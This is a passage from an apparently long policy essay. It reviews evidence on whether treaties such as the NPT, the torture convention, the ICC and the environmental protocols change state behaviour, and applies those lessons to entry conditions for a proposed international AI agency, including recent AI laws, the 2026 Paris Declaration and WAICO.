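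If the promise itself restrains members, most should stay non-nuclear even as joint enforcement weakens, whereas more should start weapons programmes if coercion was the main restraint. SWP knows of no American ally that has decided to build nuclear weapons, although politicians in several countries are debating it. But a state can get closer to having them without breaking the treaty. For example, the United States now allows South Korea to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel for civilian purposes, which would shorten the time South Korea needed to build a weapon.

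### Landmines

The Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel landmines, which are useful in war but rarely decide whether a state survives. Most states that joined had no stocks at the time. In *International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues studied countries where the organization Geneva Call had asked armed groups to sign a similar pledge. In a simple comparison, governments that had joined the convention were less likely to use mines. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the armed groups' decisions to sign, which can pressure a government to join.

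For the armed groups themselves, the pledge seemed to have no effect until the researchers corrected for selection, and then it reduced mine use. Geneva Call tends to approach groups that use mines, so its signatories include many hard cases. Correcting for selection can therefore reveal an effect as well as remove one. A body that sought out the worst offenders might look ineffective even if it changed many of them.

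### Torture and women's rights

Simmons notes that other governments seldom sacrifice much to stop a state from mistreating its own citizens. Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) compared the records of 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Members of human rights treaties generally had better records than non-members. But after Hathaway allowed for influences such as wealth and democracy, members often had worse records than expected. She suggested that governments may join to express support for rights, and that the credit they get for joining relieves the pressure on them to change.

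Selection could also explain this finding. As Vreeland argued, dictatorships that allow several parties may both torture more and sign more, even if signing has no effect on torture. In *Estimating the Effects of Human Rights Treaties on State Behavior*, Daniel Hill (2010) tried to remove such differences by matching members with similar non-members. Members of the torture convention and the covenant on civil and political rights still had worse records, while members of the women's rights convention had better ones.

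Lupu found the same divide in a milder form. Ratifying the women's convention seemed to significantly improve women's political, economic and social rights. Ratifying the other two had no significant effect on violent abuses such as torture and killings without trial. This fits the idea that commitments work better when governments have less to lose, since allowing women to stand for office rarely brings down a government. But women's rights are also easier to observe than torture, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the stakes.

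Conrad and Ritter (2011), in *Tenure, Treaties, and Torture*, looked more directly at what governments stand to lose. In their account, joining a human rights treaty makes it easier for victims to sue, which gives a leader a reason to repress less. It also encourages people to protest, which gives the leader a reason to repress more. Write φ for the expected cost of lawsuits per unit of repression, ε for the amount the treaty adds to it, and β for the boost the treaty gives to protesters' chances of success. Let D be how far the leader's chance of staying in office would fall if the protesters won. Solving their model gives

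Repression outside the treaty = D / (1 + φ)²

Repression inside the treaty = β + D / (1 + φ + ε)²

D is larger for a secure leader, who is already more likely to stay in office. Suppose φ is 0.2, ε is 0.1 and β is 0.02. Joining then lowers repression by about 8 percent if D is 0.45 but raises it by about 4 percent if D is 0.15, because at the lower value the boost to protesters outweighs the threat of lawsuits.

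Conrad and Ritter found less torture under secure leaders who had joined the torture convention, and no effect under insecure ones. They used von Stein's model to correct for selection, so the result depends on assumptions like those in the dispute over Article VIII. If the result holds, the convention restrained governments only when they did not feel threatened.

### When closer monitoring looks like more abuse

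Most of these studies rely on yearly scores that researchers base on reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department. In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved over Time* (2014), Christopher Fariss argued that scores from different years are not comparable because monitors now have better access to information, look in more places and count more kinds of treatment as abuse.

Suppose a country's police tortured 100 people in 1985 and monitors learned of 20 of them. In 2005 the police tortured 50 people and monitors learned of 40. If the country joined the torture convention in 1995, a researcher relying on reported cases would conclude that its conduct got worse after it joined, even though torture had halved.

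Fariss combined the yearly scores with records of events such as mass killings. Researchers revise those records when they find new evidence. His model allowed for the possibility that the standard behind the yearly reports had become stricter over time. On this measure, respect for human rights had improved, and he later found that states that ratified human rights treaties tended to behave better.

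David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov (2018) raised a serious objection in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* They replaced the data on torture and other abuses less severe than mass killing with random numbers, and the model still showed the same improvement. They concluded that the improvement came from a decline in mass killings. When they gave every kind of abuse a similar influence on the result, the improvement disappeared. A decline in mass killings is poor evidence of whether a treaty against torture works.

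If monitoring has become stricter everywhere, comparing members with non-members in the same year removes part of the problem. But members of the torture convention have to report regularly to a United Nations committee, so joining may expose more abuse. The apparent harm from joining is therefore doubtful. Fariss's correction doesn't show that the convention reduced torture either, because states that were already improving may have been more likely to join.

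An AI agency would face the same problem. If its inspectors improved faster than its members' conduct, recorded violations would rise while actual violations fell.

### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court, which began work in 2002, can try individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity when national courts fail to. If the court mainly screens states rather than changing them, most members should be peaceful states with good courts, because they can join at little risk.

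Beth Simmons and Allison Danner argued in *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* (2010) that some states with violent pasts also have a reason to join the court. A government fighting a civil war may want to convince its opponents that it will stop committing atrocities. If its own courts are too weak to punish it, its opponents have little reason to trust that promise. Joining exposes its leaders to prosecution if they break their word. Simmons and Danner found that states with recent civil violence and weak accountability at home joined readily, while violent states with stronger institutions tended to stay out. In the first group, joining was associated with tentative steps towards peace.

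Terrence Chapman and Stephen Chaudoin found almost the opposite in *Ratification Patterns and the International Criminal Court* (2013). In their data, peaceful democracies were the most likely to join, and undemocratic states with weak courts and a history of violence tended to stay out. The disagreement is about the states that matter most to the argument, so the case for credible commitment is far from settled. Even if Simmons and Danner are right about who joined, some governments may have joined because their wars were already winding down. Others may have expected the court to prosecute their enemies. Uganda's government, for example, asked the court to investigate the rebels it was fighting.

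Judith Kelley's *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (2007) offers better evidence that a promise can affect what governments do. The United States asked governments to agree never to surrender Americans to the court, and threatened to cut military aid to many members that refused. Many states had joined the court before they faced this choice. Kelley found that members were more likely to refuse if they strongly supported the court or had a strong rule of law at home. The link with the rule of law suggests that some governments refused because they had made a commitment, not only because they liked the court. But they risked losing aid, which is a much smaller sacrifice than handing over their own president.

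The Philippine case shows that the International Criminal Court's penalty can come too late to change conduct. The country was already a member when thousands of people died in President Rodrigo Duterte's campaign against drugs. His government withdrew after the court's prosecutor began looking into the killings, but the court kept its jurisdiction over crimes from the period of membership. Philippine police arrested Duterte on the court's warrant in 2025, after he had left office and his family had fallen out with his successor.

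### Treaties across fields

Steven Hoffman and colleagues compared these fields in a 2022 review, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They found that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, while treaties in other fields mostly did not. The team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's impact, Hoffman explains in a summary for Democracy Without Borders, a civil society group. Only 82 of those studies reported enough detail for the team to combine their results, according to an interview in Nautilus, *Do international treaties work?*

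The review fits the idea that promises bind less when governments have more at stake, but trade treaties also tend to have better information and stronger enforcement. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, recommend enforcement mechanisms to make other treaties more effective. Enforcement was the only design feature in the review that looked likely to help, which agrees with Downs, although states may also be more willing to accept enforcement in treaties they already intend to keep.

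Combining studies does not remove selection bias if most of them share it. The human rights results may make treaties look worse than they are, for the reasons Fariss gave. The trade results may be less reliable than they appear, since the 2025 review by Campos and colleagues found that estimates of the WTO's effect vary widely, even in whether the effect is positive or negative. The Hoffman review is good evidence that treaties do not work automatically, but it cannot show how a particular treaty would perform.

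### The closest comparison for AI

The table compares the main cases. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence so far.

| Commitment | What a government may have to give up | Ease of seeing a breach | Who can punish a breach | Evidence that it changed conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open payments | A way to save foreign currency in a crisis | High | Investors | Moderate |
| WTO entry terms | Protection for favoured industries | Fairly high | Other members | Moderate before entry, thin afterwards |
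| Nuclear non-proliferation | A weapon it may want for its survival | Low at undeclared sites | Great powers, selectively | Moderate, but hard to separate from coercion |
| Landmine ban | A useful weapon | Medium | Few states try | Weak for governments |
| Torture convention | A way of holding on to power | Low | Courts, often years later | Weak, except perhaps under secure leaders |
| Women's rights convention | Usually little that threatens its rule | Fairly high | Courts and campaigners at home | Moderate |
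| International Criminal Court | Its leaders' safety from prosecution | Medium | The court, if states make arrests | Disputed |

Commitments can still change what states do when the stakes are high, since the evidence that the NPT has done so is stronger than the evidence for the torture convention. One likely reason is that states benefit when their rivals give up nuclear weapons, which gives them a reason to restrain themselves in return and to help punish states that cheat. A government gains much less when another government stops torturing its own citizens.

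Nuclear weapons are therefore probably the best comparison for advanced AI. Only a few states can develop the most capable systems, each may fear falling behind the others, and the same technology has civilian and military uses. This dual use makes cheating easier to disguise, but Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that it also makes backing down less embarrassing, because a government caught with a suspicious nuclear programme can give it up while insisting that it was always peaceful. A government caught training a forbidden AI model might do the same.

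But inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium, while someone can copy a trained AI model without leaving any material to count. Data centres are easier to find, but inspectors would also need to know what the computers inside were doing. A state can also run nuclear power stations without building nuclear weapons, whereas the most commercially valuable AI systems may be the ones that worry other governments. Limits on them could be expensive even for a state with no military plans.

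The biggest difference between the NPT and an AI agency is which states would have to change. The NPT let its five recognized nuclear powers keep their weapons, and the strongest of them pressed other states to go without. An agency meant to change how the most capable AI is developed would have to restrain the leading AI states, including some that no other state is strong enough to coerce. In that respect, it would be more like the arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which each side's main response to cheating was to stop restraining itself.

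## When founders write entry standards to match their own practice

Most treaties do not divide their members as openly as the NPT does, but a rule that applies to everyone can have a similar result if the founders write it to match what they already do.

Suppose three founders that open 80, 60 and 50 percent of their factories to inspection are drafting a rule on factory inspections, and all three must agree on the text. The founder at 50 percent resists a higher requirement because it would have to change most, while the other two already meet a 50 percent requirement. If they settle on 50, all three comply from the first day without changing anything. A fourth state that opens only 10 percent and applies five years later must open another 40 percent of its factories to get in. The rule therefore only screens the founders, but it may constrain the latecomer if that state values membership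 enough to open them.

Founders can set a higher standard if they compensate the state that would have to change most, or exclude it. Environmental treaties show how often founders set higher standards, because these treaties usually measure emissions against a stated baseline.

### Rival plans for the ozone layer

In early 1985, governments were negotiating limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The Toronto Group, which included the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries, mainly wanted deep cuts in aerosol sprays. Several of its members had already banned most of these sprays. The European Economic Community (EEC), the EU's forerunner, wanted a cap on production capacity and a 30 percent cut in aerosol use, both of which it had adopted in 1980.

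The European Commission's *Some Observations on the Alternative control Measures Proposed for Article 2* (1985) made a fair case against the Toronto plan. Between 1976 and 1983, aerosol sales by the main Western producers halved, but sales for other uses grew by 4.5 percent a year. If those other uses kept growing at even 3 percent a year, total output would triple before 2030, even with no growth in aerosols.

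The EEC's proposed cap on production capacity would have taken years to restrain its own producers, because their plants were running at about 65 percent of capacity and could raise output by roughly half before reaching the limit. A country with no plants would have had its capacity frozen at zero, so the European Commission had to offer developing countries an exemption for their vital needs.

Benedick (2005), an American negotiator, recalled that European companies wanted to protect their dominance and delay the cost of switching to other products. During the talks, the Americans found an official EEC instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. Benedick represented the opposing side, but the EEC's proposal does look like one its producers could accept.

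The 1985 talks ended without any limits. British scientists then reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 the Montreal Protocol set cuts well beyond what either side had proposed. In 1989 the EEC's ministers went further and agreed to end CFC production and consumption by 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *W. Europeans to Ban Gases Destroying Ozone Layer*. Existing practice explains governments' positions in 1985 fairly well, but not the agreement they reached in 1987.

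### Whether the Montreal targets required anything new

The Montreal targets may still have been close to what rich states already wanted, as Downs and colleagues argued. *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (Murdoch and Sandler, 1997) tested this on CFC cuts in the late 1980s. In its model, each state cuts its emissions only as far as the benefit to its own people justifies the cost, so richer states make larger cuts, almost in proportion to their income. The data fitted this pattern, and countries with more political and civil freedom also cut more. *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (Sandler and Murdoch, 1994) had concluded from similar tests that the treaty might be "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation".

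Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that many of the emission figures were estimates used to fill gaps in the data, and that these estimates overstated the cuts. The method of filling the gaps also seemed to create the link with income. When Wagner used the figures that countries had reported to the United Nations Environment Programme, the pattern disappeared.

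In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, Murdoch and Sandler (2009) replied that governments at the time were responding to the estimates, so a study of their decisions should use those estimates. This may be right about what governments believed about one another, but the study also has to explain the actual cuts, which requires accurate figures. Their stronger reply is that major producers may have stockpiled CFCs before switching to substitutes, which would distort the reported figures too.

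Even a perfect correlation between income and early cuts would not rule out cooperation as a cause. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, so rich countries would have made larger early cuts even if it had changed every country's plans.

Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, reached the opposite conclusion by looking further ahead. They compared the emissions the protocol allowed with the emissions they expected from economic growth without it, and estimated that CFC production would otherwise have tripled over fifty years. Developing countries bore the greatest costs in their analysis. A fifty-year projection could easily be wrong, since cheap substitutes might have appeared anyway. But both studies could be partly right if the early targets required little of rich founders and the later ones prevented growth in poorer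 countries.

### Sulphur cuts that came before the signatures

The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required its parties to cut sulphur emissions to 30 percent below their 1980 level by 1993. Because the baseline was 1980, a state whose emissions had fallen from 100 units that year to 80 in 1985 was already two-thirds of the way to the target when the protocol opened for signature, while a state still at 100 had all 30 units to cut. Britain and the United States, both large emitters, never ratified.

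Murdoch and Sandler report in *A Tale of Two Collectives* that most European countries had met or beaten the target by the end of the 1980s. Power plants and industry produced about 85 percent of the sulphur and were fairly easy for governments to control. Much of the pollution also fell on the country that emitted it, which gave governments a reason to act without a treaty.

Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, studied 19 European countries between 1980 and 1994 and tried to correct for states choosing whether to ratify. They found that ratifiers had cut emissions significantly, but that the protocol had "no discernible effect". Two later studies also found no effect.

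Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, disagrees. For each ratifier, Isaksen built a "synthetic" comparison country from a mix of non-ratifiers around the world, weighted to match the ratifier's earlier emissions. Isaksen left out countries heavily affected by the collapse of the Soviet Union, and applied the same method to two later protocols.

| Protocol | Baseline | Main target | Estimated effect after five years | After ten years |
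|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1985 (sulphur dioxide) | 1980 | 30 percent below baseline by 1993 | −23% | −22% |
| Sofia, 1988 (nitrogen oxides) | 1987 | Back to baseline by the end of 1994 | −11% | −18% |
| Geneva, 1991 (volatile organic compounds) | Mostly a year of the state's choice from 1984 to 1990 | 30 percent below baseline by 1999, or a freeze for some | −15% | −20% |

The Helsinki estimate uses 1980 as its starting year, shortly after states had signed a general convention on air pollution. The whole 23 percent gap had opened by 1985, when the protocol opened for signature, and it did not grow over the next five years. When Isaksen used 1987 as the starting year, the year the protocol took effect, the estimate was small and statistically insignificant.

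Isaksen attributes the early cuts to the 1979 convention and to states expecting a protocol, but acknowledges that states with falling emissions may have been more willing to ratify. As in the Article VIII studies, matching cannot rule this out, because a government may have changed its plans after 1980 for its own reasons. The Helsinki evidence supports either anticipatory compliance or screening, but gives little support to the idea that making the promise changed what states did afterward.

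### When a freeze still has an effect

The Sofia Protocol comes closer to a standard that simply matches founders' existing practice, since its main target was to return emissions to their level a year before it opened for signature. The United States even got its own baseline year, 1978. Yet Isaksen estimates that after ten years, ratifiers' emissions were 18 percent lower than they would have been without the protocol, and most of that gap opened after states had signed. Holding emissions steady can require states to change their practice if emissions would otherwise have risen. The protocol also required emission standards for major new sources of pollution.

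This is the best evidence here for writing existing practice into a treaty, but it has two weaknesses. The estimate is smaller if measured from the date the protocol took effect. Many of the states that ratified it also belonged to the EEC, which was tightening its own car exhaust rules in the same period.

Founders had even more freedom under the Geneva Protocol. Most could choose their own baseline year. Bulgaria, Greece and Hungary chose to freeze their emissions rather than cut them, while Norway and Canada chose to limit the 30 percent cut to designated areas. The estimated effect was still about as large as for the other two protocols.

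Tailored targets can also bring in states that a uniform rule would keep out. Britain stayed out of the Helsinki Protocol but ratified its successor, the Oslo Protocol of 1994, which set different sulphur targets for different countries. However, tailoring the targets may have made them less demanding. Michael Finus and Sigve Tjøtta, whose work Isaksen reviews, found that the Oslo targets were very close to the cuts each state would have made in its own interest.

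### Pushing a club's rules on outsiders

Latecomers sometimes have to decide under pressure whether to adopt a founder's standard. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 group of rich countries set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has about forty members, but most other countries have committed to its standards through regional bodies. Since 2000 it has also published lists of jurisdictions that fall short, including many that are not members.

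Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that blacklisting states led international banks to move resources away from them. It also significantly increased the number of states that criminalized terrorist financing. Later research with a fuller record of listings found no significant link between listing and cross-border bank liabilities, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. Banks check clients against many other lists and buy detailed information on individual clients, so they may learn little from a list of countries. Governments may have changed their laws because they expected the list to hurt them, whether or not it did.

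The evidence that conduct changed is weaker. Many governments pass the laws but do not make their banks follow them. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* reports a preliminary finding that terrorism was still increasing three years after countries were listed. This is weak evidence against FATF, because it may list countries where terrorism is already growing. But it is a reason not to treat a new law as proof that a country has become safer.

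FATF's rich members have not always followed its rules. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and asked thousands of firms around the world to set up anonymous companies, which FATF's standards are supposed to prevent. Firms in tax havens were more likely to ask for proper identification than firms in rich countries. Founders can write a standard that matches their laws, or just how they see themselves, but not what their firms do.

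Under this kind of pressure, a state's decision to join does not show that it gained from the body's creation. Lloyd Gruber, in *Ruling the World* (2000), argued that some states have "go-it-alone power", meaning they can set up a body without the others and leave those who stay outside worse off. Suppose an outsider's trade is worth 10 before a body exists. Once the founders start favouring one another, that falls to 6 if it stays out and 8 if it meets their terms and joins. The outsider will change its conduct to meet the terms and join, but it would have preferred that nobody had founded the body.

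Daniel Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* (2007) describes when founders are likely to write standards that match their own practice. If the great powers agree with one another but many other states disagree with them, the great powers write "club standards" in small groups such as FATF and use their large markets to spread them. If the great powers disagree among themselves, Drezner expects rival standards, or sham ones that nearly everyone signs and nobody enforces.

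Founders still have good reasons to start from existing practice. A government that has already tried a rule knows roughly how burdensome it is and where it fails. Founders can also agree on such a rule quickly, and the Sofia Protocol suggests that adopting it may keep them from lowering their own standards later. But they may mistake the changes they impose on others for a shared sacrifice.

### What AI laws already require

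The founders of an AI agency could copy several existing laws, including New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). The framework covers catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

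California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on frameworks but gives developers 15 days to report most incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027 and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The EU's AI Act instead requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by simulating attacks, and to assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

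The table compares these laws with terms that an agency might set, leaving aside differences in which models each law covers.

| Possible entry term | Closest existing law | Who would have to do more |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers publish a safety framework | California; New York from 2027 | The EU, which requires risk management but not full publication |
| Developers report serious incidents within 72 hours | New York from 2027 | California, which usually allows 15 days; the EU, whose Act sets no number of hours |
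| Developers test models to a required standard | EU | California and New York, which mainly require developers to disclose their own methods |
| Independent auditors check large developers every year | Illinois from 2028 | California, New York and the EU |
| The government can take a dangerous model off the market | EU | California and New York |
| The government approves each model before release | None of the four | All four |
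| The agency's inspectors see confidential incident reports | None of the four | All four |

An agency would admit countries rather than US states, and as of early December 2026 Congress had not passed a national law comparable to California's or New York's. Even a term copied from California's law would therefore require the federal government to act or to find a way of relying on state law. It would require much less of the companies, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published safety frameworks before any law made them do so. A treaty that required such frameworks could therefore lead to new American legislation while hardly changing what the companies do.

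China would bring its own practice to the talks. Since 2023 it has required security assessments and algorithm registration for public AI services that could influence opinion. China might therefore accept a rule requiring government review before release more easily than the United States or the EU would, although the Chinese system focuses largely on content. If each government proposes the rule it already has, as both sides did over CFCs in 1985, the talks could end in rival standards of the kind Drezner describes.

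Founders could agree only on terms that all their laws already contain, which would be quick but change very little. Or they could take the strictest workable term from each law. The EU would then have to adopt annual audits, for instance, and the United States would have to adopt required testing. Both would have to change, but only by adopting rules that at least one government had already found acceptable. However, Illinois's audits and New York's reporting rule have yet to be tried, so neither quite counts as existing practice in 2026.

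Sharing incident reports would be new for everyone. New York exempts them from its public records law, as Bot Mutiny notes. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that American states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Giving the reports to an agency with foreign inspectors would be much harder, since they may describe model weaknesses that rivals would like to exploit.

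### Testing a draft against its founders

Before founders adopt a term, an independent reviewer should compare it with both the current law in each founding state and the current conduct of that state's developers, because law and conduct can differ a lot. Suppose a draft requires outside experts to test every highly capable model before release. One founder has no such law, but its companies already have 90 percent of their models tested. Another has the law but doesn't enforce it, and only 70 percent of its companies' models are tested. Comparing laws alone would suggest that only the first founder has to change, when the second has to raise its testing rate by 30 percentage points and the first by only 10.

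The assessors should then estimate how conduct would change without the rule. If competition would push the first founder's companies from 90 percent down to 50 within five years, a rule that kept them at 100 would eventually have an effect of 50 points. Without this step, the assessors would dismiss a freeze like Sofia's as worthless. The estimate will be uncertain, and founders will be tempted to predict a steep decline so that their promises look generous. The assessors should therefore publish their reasons and later check the forecast against the conduct of similar companies in countries that stayed out.

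States may change early because they expect a treaty, so the best date for the comparison is probably just before serious talks begin, with a record of what each government was already planning. New York's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), so the state will soon have some of the necessary data for its own developers.

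A founder that already meets every entry term isn't necessarily acting in bad faith, because it may have acted before the others. But if all the founders already meet the terms and none is likely to fall below them later, the terms can change only the states that join afterward. Checking proposed terms against current practice would have been useful in 1985, when the European Commission recommended a production cap that, by its own figures, EEC producers might not have reached until 2000.

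## AI entry conditions that cost non-frontier states nothing

A founding state can meet an entry condition without changing anything if its laws already match it. Other states can do so because they have nothing the condition applies to. For example, a landlocked state could promise to turn unsafe oil tankers away from its ports, and it would keep that promise whether or not its government cared about protecting the sea. Most states are in this position with advanced AI, since few have developers that can build the most capable models.

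The burden of a condition therefore depends on a state's capability as well as its intent. Suppose an agency requires members to test every highly capable model developed on their territory before release, and that membership is worth 10 to any state. The burden of each test is 1 for a willing government, mostly in staff and delay, and 4 for an unwilling one, because it would rather release models that might fail.

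| Models developed per year | Cost to a willing state | Cost to an unwilling state | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Both |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | Both |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | Willing only |
| 12 | 12 | 48 | Neither |

Write a for the cost per model to a willing state, b for the cost to an unwilling one, k for the number of models and B for the value of membership. By the signalling model described earlier, joining reveals intent only if

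ak ≤ B < bk

With these numbers, that holds for states that develop between three and ten models a year. Stricter tests would not help with states that develop none, because those states have no models to test. If half of them would ignore the rule once they had models, then half of the ones that join would too.

In the bottom row, a willing state with twelve models stays out while an unwilling state with none gets in, so anyone who inferred states' intentions from the membership list would be wrong about both.

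### What each term would cost

In the table, host states are those that rent out large data centres to foreign frontier developers but have none of their own. The table compares the burden that six possible entry conditions would place on host states, frontier states, and states with neither frontier developers nor large data centres.

| Term | Frontier state | Host state | State with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
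| Test models before release | Testing staff, delays, some models withheld | Nothing | Nothing |
| Report large training runs | Rivals learn what its developers are doing | Operators must track their customers | Nothing |
| Let inspectors into large data centres | Risk to commercial and military secrets | Some customers may leave | Nothing |
| Cap the size of training runs | Lost revenue and perhaps a lost lead | Lost rental income | Nothing directly |
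| Pay annual dues | Trivial | Usually small | Heavy for the poorest, unless dues reflect income |
| Report serious incidents | Exposes weaknesses in its models | Must report thefts and break-ins at data centres | Nothing, or a reporting office if the duty covers AI in use |

The testing row assumes that the duty falls on the state where a model is developed. An agency could instead require members to keep untested models off their markets. Every member would then have a ban to enforce, and a small state might lose access to a popular model if the developer refused to test it.

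Reporting large training runs would take a host state some work. Laws usually define a large run by its compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training uses 40 percent of this capacity. A customer that rents the whole site will reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. If the customer splits the run between similar sites in two countries, neither government will see the full total. The operators would have to record who used how many chips and for how long, and the two governments would have to share these records.

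A cap on training might even benefit a state with no developers, because it would stop the leaders from pulling further ahead. The state might also wait longer for better medicines or software. Either way, its support for a cap is poor evidence that it would accept one if it had AI companies of its own.

Entry conditions usually burden frontier states most, but equal dues weigh most on states with small budgets. If fifty members split a budget of $50 million equally, each pays $1 million. That is 0.2 percent of spending for a government with a budget of $500 million, and 0.00002 percent for one that spends $5 trillion. But paying dues, like paying any entrance fee, is weak evidence of a state's intent.

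Incident reporting is more promising. An AI system can go badly wrong in a hospital or tax office in any country. If the reporting duty covers such cases, a state without developers has to set up an office, collect reports and pass on some embarrassing ones. This would be harder for a government that likes to hide its failures than for an open one. A state's reports would therefore show how open it is about using AI, but not whether it would restrain a developer.

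### The September call

On 21 September 2026, a group of governments published a call for tighter control of the most capable AI models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories at launch from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. Stanciuc counted 21 countries in the version that the Dutch government published a day later. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

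The call urges companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It urges governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also urges UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

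Signing committed nobody to any of this. If states put the call into practice, the testing would fall mainly on American and Chinese developers, whose governments were absent. Canada and Germany have AI companies, but these are well behind the leaders. Verification would have more effect on signatories such as Ireland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which host large data centres, but none of these three offered to open one to inspectors.

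The European Commission is a partial exception. The EU has few leading developers but a large market, and the Commission can already restrict foreign models there. Insisting on testing would create work for EU officials and could cause a dispute with the US government.

The absence of the United States and China is harder to interpret. The call was not binding, so signing would not have obliged them to do anything either. But a frontier state that endorses mandatory testing will soon be asked why it has not required any, while Iceland will not. The United States also stated an objection at a UN meeting in July, arguing that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

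Seven weeks later, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) brought in some of the companies that would have to do the work. It lists nine states, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Neither the United States nor China signed. Britain is the nearest of these states to a frontier state, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google is not among the companies.

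The developers committed to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have ways of shutting models down, including during training. They also promised to support independent evaluation, but only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could keep that promise without changing anything it does. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

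Still, the company signatures matter more than most of the government ones. OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models, so a promise about shutting models down applies to something they do. Company signatures also cover developers whose own government did not sign. Sierra Leone signed too, but its most practical commitment is probably to give whistleblowers a confidential way to report concerns. Even that will have little use until the country has AI developers or other AI insiders with something to report.

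States joined quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six states on 9 November. The Dutch list published the next day added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a treaty body whose founders include a frontier state, China. Representatives of 29 countries, including Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China.

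Two days after the ceremony, Hárs (2026) wrote in *WAICO emerges* that the agreement's text was not yet public and that little was known about the admission criteria. By late August, the international lawyer Magliveras (2026) could go through the agreement article by article.

Article 10 turned out to contain no entry criteria. It opens membership to all states, though the Council, in which all members sit, has to approve each application. The agreement covers only civilian AI. Its functions include matching suppliers of AI with users, building members' capacity, coordinating technical standards and encouraging open-source development. None of these functions obliges a member to test a model, report a training run or admit an inspector.

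Members do have to pay annual contributions. The Council will set these using the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which has ten classes plus one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a state's level of development and ability to pay. This should keep dues low for the states least able to afford them.

So WAICO requires very little of anyone, and almost no policy change even from China, which founded it and is one of the two leading AI states. The September call would require a lot from frontier states if anyone carried it out, and they stayed away from it.

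States seem to join WAICO mainly for the benefits. SESEC lists training, joint research and access to AI services among WAICO's priorities, and notes that most members have limited technical capabilities. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China presents itself as "speaking up for developing countries" that are falling behind in AI. A state that expects training and technology in return for modest dues has good reason to join, whatever it thinks about safety.

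WAICO membership may reflect a state's foreign relations more than its concern about AI risk. Hárs points to Chinese investment in Serbia and to debts that left Ethiopia and Kenya with "little choice". India may have stayed out because its rival Pakistan joined, and the Philippines because of its dispute with China over the South China Sea. These explanations are guesses, and Hárs finds Thailand's absence puzzling, given its close ties with China. But the guesses are at least as plausible as the idea that WAICO's members care more about AI risk than non-members do.

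Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both the agreement on WAICO, a Chinese-led body, and the mostly Western September call for mandatory testing. Neither required them to change anything, so they did not have to make a choice between the two that might have revealed their priorities.

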